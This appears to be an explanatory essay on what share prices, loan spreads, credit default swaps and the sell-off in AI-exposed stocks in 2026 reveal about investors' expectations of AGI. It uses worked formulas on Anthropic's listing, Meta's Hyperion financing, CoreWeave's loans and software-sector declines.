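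Anthropic's business plan is better evidence about AGI expectations than the risk warnings in its prospectus, because companies list even remote risks partly so that shareholders can't sue them later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also thinks Anthropic understates the danger to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A company with that plan plainly takes very capable AI seriously, but investors can buy its shares without believing the plan.

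Buyers also have limited control over what happens to the profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, through a single share that pays them nothing. If Anthropic built AGI and its directors decided to give much of the gain away, public shareholders could do little about it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public-benefit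 status.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose that in t years a lab will be worth A if AGI has arrived and N if it hasn't, and that p is the chance of AGI by then. Today's shareholders will own less of the lab by that date, because it will issue new shares to employees and investors. If d is the fraction they lose to this dilution, and r is the yearly return they require, a fair price today is

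price = (1 − d) × [p × A + (1 − p) × N] ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Rearranging gives the implied probability, the chance of AGI that would make the price fair:

p = [price × (1 + r)ᵗ ÷ (1 − d) − N] ÷ (A − N)

Take a lab priced at $900 billion, and assume five years, a required return of 15% and dilution of 20%. For investors to earn their return, the lab must on average be worth

$0.9 trillion × 1.15⁵ ÷ 0.8 ≈ $2.26 trillion

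in five years. If it would be worth $10 trillion with AGI and $1 trillion without, then

p = (2.26 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1) ≈ 14%

If AGI would make the lab worth $50 trillion, the valuation implies a less than 3% chance of AGI. Without AGI, investors would still earn more than 15% a year if the lab became worth $2.5 trillion.

The table repeats the calculation with real prices, keeping the same period, return and dilution. The column headings give the lab's value in five years with AGI and without it.

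| Price | Value today | $10tn with, $1tn without | $50tn with, $1tn without | $10tn with, $2.5tn without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 round | $0.97tn | 16% | 3% | None needed |
| Anthropic, late-November low | $0.98tn | 16% | 3% | None needed |
| Anthropic, offer price | $1.10tn | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenAI, December 2026 round | $1.25tn | 24% | 4% | 9% |
| Anthropic, 3 December | $1.57tn | 33% | 6% | 19% |

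Under the first set of assumptions, Anthropic's implied chance of AGI doubled from 16% to 33% in under two weeks. Investors are unlikely to have changed their minds about AGI by that much. Technology shares had been falling and then recovered, and traders knew that index funds would soon have to buy. A swing in the price probably reflects a change in what investors think Anthropic will earn, or in how much risk they will accept, much more than a change in when they expect AGI.

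The value without AGI is the most debatable assumption. If in five years Anthropic keeps 25% of its revenue as profit and investors pay 25 times that profit, the company would be worth 6.25 times its revenue. A value of $1 trillion would then require revenue of $160 billion, only about double what it was in October. Anthropic's revenue would double in about six months at its third-quarter pace. The 33% in the last row therefore depends on a rather pessimistic view of the business.

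Justifying the 3 December price with no chance of AGI requires a much higher value in five years, about $3.95 trillion. On the same assumptions, the company would then need revenue of about $630 billion, which means growing 51% a year. That is nearly the $650 billion that JPMorgan's analysts thought the whole industry needed to earn a decent return. An investor could believe this of a company whose revenue has just grown 13-fold, but AI would have to replace or assist an enormous amount of paid work, which would make very useful AI harder to distinguish from AGI.

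The other inputs are no more certain. The 33% falls to 24% if investors require a 10% return, and rises to 55% if they require 25%, as some venture investors would from a company this risky. The assumed 20% dilution may be too low. Before Anthropic enlarged its share sale, its filing listed about 2.8 billion shares that employees and others could receive through options and stock awards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Those shares alone would dilute existing holders by almost 18%, though people who use options pay something for their shares.

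The formula also values a dollar the same with and without AGI. If a dollar were worth 3.2 times as much after AGI, as in the example from *Hedging the Singularity*, the $10 trillion would count as $32 trillion and the implied chance would fall from 33% to about 10%.

So we can't infer the probability of AGI from the price alone, because the price also depends on other unknowns, including how much Anthropic would be worth if AGI arrived. An investor who thought AGI was 50% likely within five years would find $1.57 trillion a fair price if AGI would make Anthropic worth $6.9 trillion. An investor who thought it was only 6% likely would find the same price fair if AGI would make the company worth $50 trillion.

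### Terms that change what a price means

**Repayment rights.** Late investors in a private company usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold at a low price. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 1% of a lab and expects the lab to be worth either $10 trillion or $200 billion in five years. With the same dilution and required return as before, ordinary shares would be worth buying only if the investor gave the $10 trillion outcome at least a 24% chance. With preferred shares, a 14% chance would be enough, because the investor would get back $10 billion in the bad outcome instead of $1.6 billion.

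Reported valuations don't account for this difference, because they multiply the price of the newest preferred share by the total number of shares, including ordinary ones with no such protection. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by the finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, examined the contracts of 135 American start-ups valued above $1 billion and estimated that their reported valuations were on average 48% too high. Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists, so Anthropic's price on the stock market is a better measure than its May valuation, or OpenAI's.

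**Suppliers as shareholders.** The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They supplied over a fifth of the money, and all of them sell chips or computing, or make parts for companies that do. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes Amazon, too, as both an investor and a supplier.

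A supplier can afford to overpay for a lab's shares because some of the money comes back as profit on the lab's orders. Suppose a chipmaker earns $60 of gross profit on every $100 of sales and puts $1 billion into a lab. If the lab spends all of it on chips that it wouldn't otherwise have bought, the chipmaker gets $600 million back, so the shares cost it a net $400 million. It could come out ahead even if it thought the shares were worth half what it paid. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's listing than for a private round, because ordinary investors paid the same $83 and got no orders in return. Suppliers also can't count on all the orders, because about $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

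**Small share sales.** The public bought about 8.5% of Anthropic. OpenAI's $11 billion sale would cover less than 1% of the company. When so few shares are for sale, the most optimistic buyers can take them all, while investors who think the price is far too high stay away. Some of those buyers do expect AGI, such as the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which owns a stake in Anthropic. Valuing all 13.2 billion shares at the price these buyers pay treats their opinion as everyone's. Pessimists can bet against a listed company by borrowing its shares and selling them, but they have no easy way to do that with OpenAI.

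**Limits on returns.** From 2019 OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the caps when it reorganised in October 2025. A cap makes a price harder to interpret, because an investor who pays the same amount for a smaller potential payoff must think that payoff more likely. If Anthropic's shareholders could never receive more than $5 trillion in total, the 3 December price would imply a 74% chance of AGI instead of 33%. Anthropic's public-benefit duty doesn't cap returns, but an investor who expects the directors to share the gains widely should use a lower value for A.

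**State control.** A government might take control of AGI from private companies. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among Anthropic's political risks, along with its dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In a takeover, shareholders might receive fair compensation or very little. Suppose there is a 40% chance that shareholders get nothing once AGI arrives, because of the state, a rival or a catastrophe. The average value with AGI then falls from $10 trillion to $6 trillion, and the implied chance of AGI rises to 59%.

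Repayment rights, supplier deals and small share sales can all raise a lab's headline valuation, so anyone who takes it at face value will overestimate how much investors believe in AGI. Caps on returns and state control lower valuations and so have the opposite effect, but the two don't cancel out neatly. An investor who is nearly certain that AGI is coming may still refuse to pay much for a lab because they doubt that shareholders will receive the profits.

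### Labs with nothing to sell

Much of the difficulty comes from N, the value without AGI, so it helps to look at labs where N is close to zero. Safe Superintelligence fits best. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024, and it announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025. It released its first product, a tool for customising models, that October, so its later valuations are a weaker test. In March 2026 AMI Labs, co-founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money.

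With N at zero, the formula becomes much simpler:

p × A = price × (1 + r)ᵗ ÷ (1 − d)

For Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, with the same return and dilution as before, the right-hand side is about $80 billion. If success would make the lab worth $10 trillion, its investors needed to expect only a 0.8% chance of success. If success would make it worth $1 trillion, they needed to expect an 8% chance. A lab with no revenue will have to sell a lot more shares to pay for computing, so 20% dilution is probably too low. At 60% dilution, the required chances double to 1.6% and 16%.

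Here p is the chance that this lab builds AGI and its shareholders keep the gains. Someone who thought AGI was 50% likely within five years, and gave Safe Superintelligence a one-in-sixty chance of building it and keeping the gains for shareholders, would arrive at the same 0.8% as someone who put those chances at 5% and one in six. The price does show that some investors will put billions into a company whose only stated product is superintelligence. Customers' spending on coding tools can explain investment in Anthropic, but not in Safe Superintelligence.

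These labs would be worth something even if they failed, because their researchers are in great demand. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. A buyer might pay several billion dollars for such a team. With the usual repayment rights, the most recent investors would recover much of what they bet on superintelligence. Investors in AMI Labs may also be hedging. LeCun has long argued that today's language models won't reach human-level intelligence, so their investment is partly a bet that the leading labs are on the wrong path.

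The sums are also small. The three labs' valuations add up to about $49 billion, roughly 3% of Anthropic's on 3 December, and the $2 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised was under 2% of what Anthropic raised in its listing. A few venture firms and technology companies can set prices like these with a small part of their money, and they routinely invest in companies that will probably fail. Pension funds and ordinary share funds mostly had no chance to buy, so these rounds don't show what they would have paid.

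## What do loan terms for data centres and chips reveal?

Loan terms are evidence of how likely lenders think a borrower is to fail. They provide very little evidence of whether lenders expect AGI, because lenders get no share of a borrower's extra profits. Goldman Sachs describes holding a lot of AI debt as "concentration without the upside", according to FXStreet (2026).

A lender's opinion about AGI affects loan terms only if AGI would change the chance of repayment. Suppose a lender thinks a data-centre company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year without AGI and a 1% chance with it. If the lender comes to think AGI is 50% likely rather than impossible, its estimate falls from 5% to 3%. It could then accept a lower interest rate, but it might also accept that lower rate because a richer company guaranteed the loan. AGI could also make default more likely, for instance if AI designed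 much better chips that made the borrower's old ones worthless.

### How much risk does a spread cover?

A credit spread is the extra yearly interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same length. Suppose the spread is 2.5 percentage points, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. On $100, the extra interest is $2.50 a year and a default costs $60. The lender breaks even when

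chance of default × 60% = 2.5%

which gives a chance of about 4% a year, or 19% over five years.

That is close to the highest chance of default that the spread could imply, because lenders also want to be paid for holding debt that is hard to sell and for the risk that many borrowers default together in bad times. If those payments make up half the spread, the implied chance of default is only about 2% a year. The estimate also depends on the assumed loss. If good collateral (property that lenders can seize) would limit the loss to 30%, the same spread could compensate lenders for a chance of default of about 8% a year.

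### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025, Meta arranged to build Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, without borrowing the money itself. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture behind it and Meta owns 20%, according to the investment blogger findvalue23 in *Study*. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reports that $27.3 billion of securities were sold to pay for it, and that funds and accounts managed by PIMCO were the majority investors. AllMind's *Meta closes record $30 billion deal to fund giant Louisiana data centre* describes the debt as bonds due in 2049 with an A+ rating, well inside "investment grade", the safer class of debt. It reports an expected spread of 2.25 percentage points.

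Meta will rent the campus from June 2029, and the rent will pay the bondholders. The lease has five periods of four years, so it can run until the bonds mature, but Meta can leave at the end of any period. Hyperscalers usually sign for at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site. To make up for the short commitment, Meta gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves during that time and certain conditions apply, it must make a capped payment that depends on the campus's value at the time. Meta also bears much of the construction risk. It covers costs above 105% of the budget and must pay rent even if the buildings are late, though it gets that rent back gradually through credits.

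In a simplified repayment schedule, if the bonds pay 6.5% a year and the joint venture repays them like a mortgage, in equal yearly instalments over the 20-year lease, each instalment would be about $2.5 billion.

| Time since the lease began | Debt remaining | What protects lenders if Meta leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $24.2 billion | Meta's guarantee, up to the cap, and the campus |
| 16 years | $8.5 billion | The campus alone, once the guarantee ends |

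If Meta left after four years and the campus was worth $15 billion, lenders would be $9.2 billion short and would rely on Meta to cover the difference. Any loss beyond the cap would fall first on the joint venture's owners and then on the lenders. For most of the bonds' life, lenders therefore depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and Meta could pay out of its advertising profits even if AI disappointed.

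Meta's own bonds give an idea of what the extra risk costs. On 30 October 2025 it sold a 30-year bond at a spread of 0.98 percentage points, according to the business-school magazine IESE Insight. Hyperion's lenders were to get about 1.3 points more than that, or roughly $350 million a year on the whole debt. Some of the extra compensates lenders for a complicated deal and for bonds that are harder to sell, and the rest pays for Meta's freedom to leave. Bisnow reports that Meta's leaders value this freedom because they don't know how much computing they will need for training AI in the long run. A company could have that uncertainty about how many buildings it will need in 2033 even if it expects superintelligence.

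### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave buys AI chips and rents them to other companies. It often borrows through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the chips and collects the customers' payments. Three of its loans in 2026 had quite different terms, and comparing them helps show what lenders care about.

The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) reports that part of the March loan has a fixed rate of about 5.9%, while the rest costs 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark rate for very short, safe loans. The collateral includes contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Converge Digest reports that the loan is also non-recourse, which normally means that lenders can seize the collateral but can't pursue the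 parent company for any shortfall.

The May loan depended on two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, which is below investment grade, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). CoreWeave paid 4.5 percentage points over SOFR, half a point less than lenders had first discussed. In August, CoreWeave (2026) paid 5.5 points for a loan that lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it.

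The last column of the table is the spread divided by a 60% loss, so it gives the highest yearly chance of default that the interest could cover.

| Loan | Amount | Length | Spread over SOFR | Moody's rating | Customers | Chance of default covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | 6 years | 2.25 points | A3 | Meta | 3.8% |
| May | $3.1 billion | 5.5 years | 4.50 points | Ba2 | Two without investment-grade ratings | 7.5% |
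| August | $2.6 billion | 5 years | 5.50 points | Ba2 | Several, on contracts averaging three years | 9.2% |

All three loans paid for AI computing equipment, but the spread doubled between March and May, most likely because Meta is much more certain to pay its bills than the customers behind the May loan. As long as Meta pays, the March lenders can get their money back even if the chips lose most of their value. If the chips are worth little when the contracts end, the loss falls on CoreWeave's shareholders, who own whatever remains after the lenders have been paid.

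### Do short loans show doubt about AI?

Most of these lenders want signed contracts that last as long as the loan, and repayment within about six years. A sceptic could infer that the lenders doubt anyone will want the chips after that.

The August loan directly tests this inference, because lenders agreed to rely on roughly two years of rent that no customer had promised. CoreWeave called this a sign of confidence in the long-term value of its Nvidia chips. CoreWeave has a motive to say so, but the interest rate gives an independent check. The August loan had the same ratings as the May loan, but its rate was one percentage point higher. Different customers and market changes between the two loans may explain some of that gap, but suppose all of it compensated lenders for the risk that customers won't renew.

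Suppose also that CoreWeave's vehicle repays each $100 in five yearly instalments of $20. The extra point earns lenders $1 in the first year, 80 cents in the second and so on, or $3 in total. When a three-year contract ends, they are still waiting for $40. If the customer left and lenders could recover only half of that, they would lose $20. The extra interest therefore covers a chance of about

$3 ÷ $20 = 15%

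On these assumptions, lenders thought the chips would probably still earn enough in 2029 to repay the loans. They could think this without expecting AGI, because repayment requires only enough ordinary customers for chips that will be three years old by then.

Lenders also keep terms short to get their money back before the collateral wears out. Car loans are much shorter than mortgages for this reason, not because lenders doubt the future of driving. CoreWeave designed the May loan to match the useful life of the chips, though investors disagree about how long that is. Hyperion's lenders accepted a 24-year term partly because buildings last longer than chips and partly because they had Meta's backing. The OECD thinks lenders' risks are becoming more like those of shareholders, because it is uncertain how long data centres will last and what they will be worth as collateral.

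A lender who expected AGI by 2030 might also want a short loan, because rapid progress could make today's chips obsolete sooner. Accepting low interest in return for a share of the gains, such as the right to convert the debt into shares, would be better evidence of optimism. Anthropic issued notes of this kind before its listing. The buyers must think the company could become far more valuable, but they may expect that value to come from a coding business rather than AGI.

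### Oracle and default insurance

The software company Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, including for OpenAI, which signed a $300 billion deal with it. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and another $25 billion in 2026, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), who runs investment-grade lending in North America for the asset manager Invesco. Buyers of ordinary company bonds rely on the whole business for repayment, so Oracle's older software products help protect them. But Oracle's credit ratings, around BBB, are much weaker than Meta's or Alphabet's.

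Investors can insure Oracle's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if Oracle defaults. BondbloX, a bond-trading platform, reported that the fee for five-year insurance rose from 0.43% to over 1.10% of the insured amount over two months in autumn 2025. Assuming investors would lose 60% of the insured amount in a default, the highest yearly chance of default implied by the fee rose from 0.7% to 1.8%.

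Many buyers of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt wanted something that would gain value if investors lost confidence in AI, and didn't expect a default. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that trading in these swaps reached about $5 billion in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025, compared with a little over $200 million a year earlier. Someone who insures $100 million of debt at 1.1% pays $1.1 million a year. If new buyers later have to pay 2%, the old contract saves its owner $900,000 a year. With four years remaining, that adds up to $3.6 million, and the owner can sell the contract for close to that sum.

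This kind of demand can push up the fee by itself, so the 1.8% is probably too high. Oracle's swaps are a better measure of how nervous investors are about AI than of whether Oracle will go bankrupt. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that fees rose most for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. It attributed the rise to both the amount of new debt and doubts about whether the projects would pay off.

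### Lending to Alphabet for 100 years

In February 2026 Alphabet became the first technology company in decades to sell a 100-year bond, according to IESE Insight. Buyers might seem to be betting that Alphabet will still exist in 2126, but they need to believe much less than that. Suppose that a bond pays 6% a year and investors require a 6% return. The final repayment of $100 is then worth only

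$100 ÷ 1.06¹⁰⁰ ≈ $0.29

today. Interest from the first 30 years makes up 83% of the bond's value, and interest from the first 50 years makes up 95%. A spread of 0.6 points would cover a 1% yearly chance of default with a 60% loss. At that rate, Alphabet would have only a 37% chance of reaching 2126 without defaulting.

Buyers do have to assume that interest rates won't rise much. If investors soon required a 12% yield, the bond's price would fall from $100 to about $50. In the simplest theory of interest rates, growth of 30% means a real rate of 31%, which would push the price below $20. For someone who expected explosive growth and trusted that theory, a century bond would be among the worst investments. In Maresca's newer model, where safe rates fall to near zero, the same bond could multiply in value.

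Many buyers of very long bonds probably don't think about AGI. Pension funds and life insurers buy them because they have promised payments decades from now. Alphabet's borrowing fits a belief in explosive growth better, since under the simplest theory, those who expect such growth should borrow for a long time at a fixed rate. But any company building data centres might like money it doesn't have to repay soon.

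### Why AI borrowers paid more in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the average spread on AI-related companies' bonds was about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade companies overall. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report published by KSL, also found that Alphabet had to offer generous terms to sell its bonds in August. A few weeks later, by contrast, the insurance broker Aon attracted $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of debt. A BlackRock manager said that some AI borrowers with AA ratings were paying almost as much as companies rated BBB.

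Fund managers told Reuters that they were worried about the amount of debt rather than default, since Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. The French bank BNP also worries more about AI companies crowding out other borrowers than about default, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. An August article on FXStreet (2026) went further and argued that no credit market was treating AI debt as a credit risk. It said that only long-term bonds had lost value, and that they would have lost it even without any data centres.

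The supply of debt explains a lot about the interest lenders charge, but its effect is partly tied to the risk of default. Some funds are close to the limit on what they may lend to one company, a limit that exists because any company might fail. If a borrower defaulted and lenders lost 60% of what they had lent, a fund with 3% of its assets in that borrower would lose 1.8% of its assets, and a fund with 6% would lose 3.6%. As the amount of debt grows, lenders may therefore want a higher interest rate even if they think default is no more likely than before.

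AI shares fell sharply in October and again in November, but on 30 November Brill put the average spread on investment-grade company bonds in the high 70s of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), about where it had been in September. Lenders to AI projects had become stricter about other terms, though. They increasingly wanted faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, stronger leases and more protection for their collateral.

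Brill's figures help explain why lenders still lend. Hyperscalers' debts have grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. Brill thinks the main danger is that companies build more than customers need. Invesco is holding back some cash because it expects better terms later. It may own bonds from the companies Brill discusses. In Bank of America's November survey, by contrast, managers most often named hyperscaler bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis.

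### What regulators fear

Regulators worry more about losses that spread than about any single loan. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's review of 14 "circular" deals since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into AI companies, which promised to spend $1.4 trillion on chips and services in return. The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). If a cloud company lends $10 billion to a lab that has promised to buy $20 billion of computing, and the lab fails, the cloud company loses money on the loan and loses its customer at the same time. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting leverage in AI, partly through rules on how much banks can lend to the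 sector.

On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. These commitments include leases and guarantees, such as Meta's for Hyperion, which may cost nothing in good times but fall due when data centres lose value. The Bank also thinks borrowing for AI may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide.

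The BIS has become more concerned over the year. In January, its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate. By June, its annual report was warning that companies rarely disclosed the terms of circular deals properly and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to several lenders, according to Fortune (2026). In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals were paying for a growing share of AI infrastructure.

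These warnings could be right even if AI companies build AGI, because competition could still keep their revenue low. Regulators also have good reason to warn about unlikely disasters, since preventing them is their job.

The January bulletin noted that AI share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. This could mean that shareholders are too optimistic, or that investors in both markets are very unsure about AI. Suppose a company owes lenders $50 and will certainly be worth $100. Its shares are worth $50, and so is its debt. If the company is instead equally likely to be worth $180 or $20, its average value is still $100, but shareholders will get either $130 or nothing, for an average of $65, while lenders will get either $50 or $20, for an average of $35. Greater uncertainty has made the shares more valuable and the debt less valuable, without anyone becoming more optimistic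 about the company. Investors who gave AGI a real chance, but feared a bust without it, would price shares and debt in this way.

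## What do falling shares of companies threatened by AI show?

An investor who expects very capable AI can buy the companies that make it or sell the companies it might replace. In early 2026, many investors sold software, data and consulting shares after Anthropic released new tools for office work, so they evidently took AI seriously as a competitor to those companies. But the sales are weak evidence that they expected AGI, because only certain businesses' shares stayed down, and many of the others recovered while AI kept improving.

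### From Chegg to the "SaaSpocalypse"

Chegg, an American company, sold homework help to students. ChatGPT could answer many of the same questions for free, and in May 2023 Chegg said that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. *Boardwalk Empire* reports that Chegg's shares dropped by more than 40% after ChatGPT emerged. ChatGPT was already hurting Chegg's business, so investors could sell the shares without any view on how capable AI would become.

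In 2026 investors sold shares in companies whose profits were still growing. On 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI assistant that can write documents and organise files, including one that reviewed contracts and tracked compliance with regulations. Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, reports that LegalZoom lost nearly 20% of its value, Thomson Reuters about 15%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer 13%. Thomson Reuters and RELX own the two best-known legal databases. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that investors had once expected such data companies to benefit greatly from AI.

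An index of North American software shares had fallen more than 20% that year by 6 February, while the S&P 500 was flat, according to S&P Global. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", meaning programs that customers rent over the internet.

The selling spread on 23 February, the day after a small firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a story written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers then spend less, which pushes struggling companies to cut more jobs. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak in October 2026. Citrini called this "a scenario, not a prediction".

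The Dow Jones index fell 821 points that Monday, the delivery company DoorDash lost 6.6% and the investment firm KKR lost 9%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Oninvest found that every company Citrini had named fell by several percent.

Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that banks and insurers use on IBM's machines. IBM's shares then sank 13.2%, their biggest daily drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). That took their loss for February to 27%, Vlastelica (2026) reported in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*.

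It is odd that a story with no news about AI could do this. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Investors were already nervous, partly because of an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer warning office workers to be afraid, which was viewed 85 million times according to Fortune (2026). Investors could have sold without thinking the scenario likely, since some may have been thinking about mass job losses for the first time and others may have expected everyone else to sell.

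### What had recovered by December

The S&P 500's software and services index fell by more than 26% between late January and its low in April. It began to recover in late June, and by 6 October it was up 5% for the year, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. A week later, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that one software fund had gained 41% since April.

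The recovery was uneven, and software shares lost some of their gains in November. According to a Financial Times article of 26 November, software shares as a group were slightly down for the year. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89%, as customers worried about break-ins by AI. Microsoft had also recovered from the early selling. But Salesforce and Adobe were still down more than 30%, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was down 58%. ServiceNow had lost nearly 43% since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

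Investors had come to think that a large customer base and private data would protect some software companies better than others. Someone who thought AI would soon do nearly all office work would have less reason to distinguish between companies in this way, since few kinds of software would be safe if customers had hardly any office staff left to use it.

The timing is also evidence that the sell-off was not a bet on AGI. AI models improved between April and October, so investors who had sold because they expected AGI should have become more worried. Instead, investors bought software shares back.

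### How a distant threat lowers today's price

A company's share price can fall sharply while its sales and adjusted profit grow, as Salesforce's did. For the quarter to 31 October, Salesforce reported revenue 13% higher and adjusted earnings per share 27% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Its share price was down 30%, so investors were paying roughly 45% less for each dollar of adjusted profit. However, net income fell by 2.5%, and revenue grew by only about 8% without Informatica, a company that Salesforce had bought. The shares fell again after the announcement because of a cautious forecast, according to Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026).

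Investors may reasonably pay less for a growing company if they come to doubt its distant profits, which, as with AI shares, make up most of the price. Suppose that a company will earn $5 a share next year, that its profit grows by 4% a year, and that investors discount future profits at 9% a year. A share is then worth

$5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) = $100

The part of that value that comes from profits more than ten years away is

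(1.04 ÷ 1.09)¹⁰ ≈ 63%

so the first ten years are worth only about $37. If investors come to think there is an 80% chance that AI will wipe out the profits after year ten, the price halves to $50, even though nobody has changed their forecast for the first ten years. The price also halves if they expect profit to shrink by 1% a year after next year instead of growing by 4%.

The table shows some of the actual falls converted in the same way. The conversion starts from 4% growth and a 9% discount rate for every company, so the results are only a rough guide for a fast-growing business like DoorDash.

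| Shares | Fall | Chance that profits vanish after ten years | Or: long-run growth drops from 4% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, 23 February | 6.6% | 11% | 3.6% |
| IBM, 23 February | 13.2% | 21% | 3.2% |
| Software index, late January to April | 26% | 42% | 2.2% |
| Intuit, January to 26 November | 58% | 93% | −2.9% |

The 26% fall in software shares required investors only to expect long-run growth of 2.2% instead of 4%. Tougher competition could easily slow growth that much. If AI lets a customer's own programmers copy a product in a few weeks, the customer can demand a discount without building the copy. In the Citrini story, a large company uses this threat to cut the price of a contract by 30%.

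### Two studies of exposed companies

When ChatGPT came out, investors generally thought AI was good for companies whose workers it could help. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) gave one of OpenAI's models 19,265 descriptions of tasks from different occupations and asked whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task took. They then used millions of public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to work out how much of each company's work was exposed to AI.

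The researchers followed share prices for two weeks after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They sorted companies into five groups by exposure. Shares in the most exposed group returned over 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed group, and the gap was similar among companies in the same industry. A later version of the study puts the total gain over the two weeks at 5%.

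This result is compatible with the falls of 2026 because the study measured what companies' workers do rather than what the companies sell. A company gains if AI makes its staff cheaper or more productive, and loses if AI gives its customers a substitute for what it sells. Both can apply to IBM, which had the workforce most exposed to AI among the largest American companies in the study. That exposure was an advantage in 2022 by the study's measure, but IBM's shares fell sharply in 2026 when AI threatened a service it sold.

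The study covers listed companies across the economy, but it relies on one event and about ten trading days. Other news in those two weeks may have favoured the same companies.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied announcements about AI agents. The three main events were an Anthropic webinar on 27 January, the reaction to its COBOL announcement on 24 February, and its report on AI and jobs on 5 March. Gong followed eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The comparison group was seven large technology companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce.

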